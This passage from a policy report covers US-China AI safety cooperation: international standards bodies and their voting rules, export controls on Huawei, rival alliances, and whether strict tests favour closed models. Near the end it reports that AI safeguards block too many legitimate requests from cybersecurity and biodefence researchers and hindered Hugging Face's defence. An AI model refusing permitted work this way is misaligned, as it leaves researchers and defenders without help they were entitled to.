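The most serious objection concerns safety measures that could weaken a country's competitive position. A country has good reason to fix a model that might crash its own banks even if its rival does nothing, but it has less reason to hold back a model for six months if the rival will use that time to catch up. Proposals for pacing try to solve this problem. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, but it is still a better match for what the governments are currently willing to do. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable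 future".

Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country. If so, American companies would have more influence on the result through Bessent's proposed regulator or the meetings promised in the White House accord than through a seat in the dialogue.

### Who writes international standards

The United States and China already write AI standards together in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It belongs to the two main international standards organisations, ISO, which covers standards in general, and IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. When the committee first met, in Beijing in April 2018, its chairman was a Huawei employee based in the United States.

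Each member country has one vote in the standards body. A private organisation represents the United States, and technology companies pay to sit on the committee that prepares the US position. A government agency casts China's vote, but companies such as Huawei and Alibaba take part in the preparatory work. Much of the expertise in both countries therefore comes from company employees.

A standard starts as a proposal. If enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, which goes back to the countries for comments and votes. The experts formally speak for themselves and not for their employers. Neither the United States nor China can block a standard alone. Final approval requires votes in favour from two thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If only participating members voted, with 22 in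 favour and 8 against, the standard would not be approved, because more than a quarter of the 30 votes would be negative.

A company will therefore gain more influence by helping to draft a standard than by focusing on votes. If its engineer writes the definition of "risk" in the first draft, that definition may still be there two years later, after dozens of countries have debated its wording. This favours large companies, which can afford to send someone to meetings for years.

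The committee's best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, such as by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. Anthropic obtained a certificate for it in January 2025. A certificate shows that an auditor found the right procedures in place. It does not establish whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and there is no comparable international standard for measuring this.

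An international standard for testing AI models would have legal weight, because World Trade Organization rules say members should generally base their technical regulations on suitable international standards, though they can depart from them for reasons such as national security. But a standard often takes two or three years to write, by which time a test for frontier models may be out of date. It would probably be better to standardise how to run and report a test, and let testers change the questions.

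### What happened with Huawei

American export rules have disrupted this kind of cooperation before. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Standards work requires engineers to explain technology to each other, and it was unclear whether American engineers now needed a licence to do so in a meeting with Huawei. A temporary licence covered work on 5G mobile standards, but the department dropped that provision in August.

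Some organisations briefly restricted Huawei. The engineers' association IEEE, for example, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers but lifted the ban within days. Many American companies instead told their own engineers to say less at standards meetings or stay away. Huawei's engineers kept attending, so a rule meant to weaken the company risked giving it more influence over the standards that everyone would use.

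In June 2020 the department changed the rule to let American companies share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. It later extended the exemption to other organisations on the list. There is no reliable count of how many engineers had stayed away, and it would be hard to identify a standard that came out differently because of their absence. But industry and several senators had complained about the effect, and the government's reversal suggests that it agreed with them.

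The exemption would only partly help the AI talks because it covers work towards a standard intended for publication. If Anthropic's engineers wanted to compare unpublished test methods with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the list, they probably could not rely on it. Zhipu AI is also on the list, having been added in January 2025. The US government could license a specific exchange, or the two governments could do the work through a public standard, which would be slower. If they do neither, company lawyers are likely to give the same advice as in 2019.

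### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China also launched its own institution in July 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Roytburg counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing has presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

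The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which protects the supply chains that AI depends on. In mid-November it and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. According to VOA, Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. China's organisation is open to more countries, but a developing country that joins may still end up in one of two camps.

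The Chinese organisation has not yet visibly produced a test or standard. Its members could have more influence in existing standards bodies such as SC 42, where eight votes out of 30 can stop a draft, but only if enough of them take part and vote together. There is no sign of this yet. A bigger risk for shared testing is that the two groups recommend different methods. Companies selling in both groups' markets would then have to test twice, and each group could claim that only its own results counted.

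### Whether strict tests favour closed models

Pakistan's warning also applies to a dispute between companies. Makers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the trained model on their own computers. They can watch how people use it, block a customer or repair a safeguard after release. Makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, can do little of this once people have downloaded the model. A standard that required constant monitoring would therefore be routine for OpenAI and impossible for DeepSeek, even if its drafters had neither company in mind.

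Clement Delangue made the best-known case for open models at the Security Council, after closed models' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face's defence. A test that rewards models for refusing anything suspicious would favour those closed models. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* supports him on this point, finding that current safeguards block too many legitimate requests from cybersecurity and biodefence researchers.

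Delangue and Nvidia both have an interest in open models. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and sells chips to anyone who wants to run open models. Jensen Huang and dozens of companies have urged Washington not to restrict such models. These interests don't make Delangue's account of the attack less accurate, but one episode is not enough to establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

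The counterargument is that a safeguard on a downloaded model lasts only until someone removes it, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be able to help with a biological weapon. The Chinese authorities share some of this worry, and their 2025 framework warns that open-source models make misuse spread more easily. Hugging Face's problem also has a narrower solution. The June executive order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access to powerful models. A company under attack might get a less restricted closed model the same way, if someone could approve it within hours.

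Shared tests could be fairer if they separately measured what a model can do with its safeguards removed and how well those safeguards work, including how often they block legitimate requests. Artificial Analysis already tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests. For an open model, the first result matters more because users can remove the safeguards. Regardless of who made it, a weak open model would pass easily, while a very powerful one might not.

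Such a test would still restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, because most Chinese developers release open-weight models. If the same dangerous ability required DeepSeek to withhold a model but only required OpenAI to add a filter, the Chinese government would have reason to ask who wrote the test.
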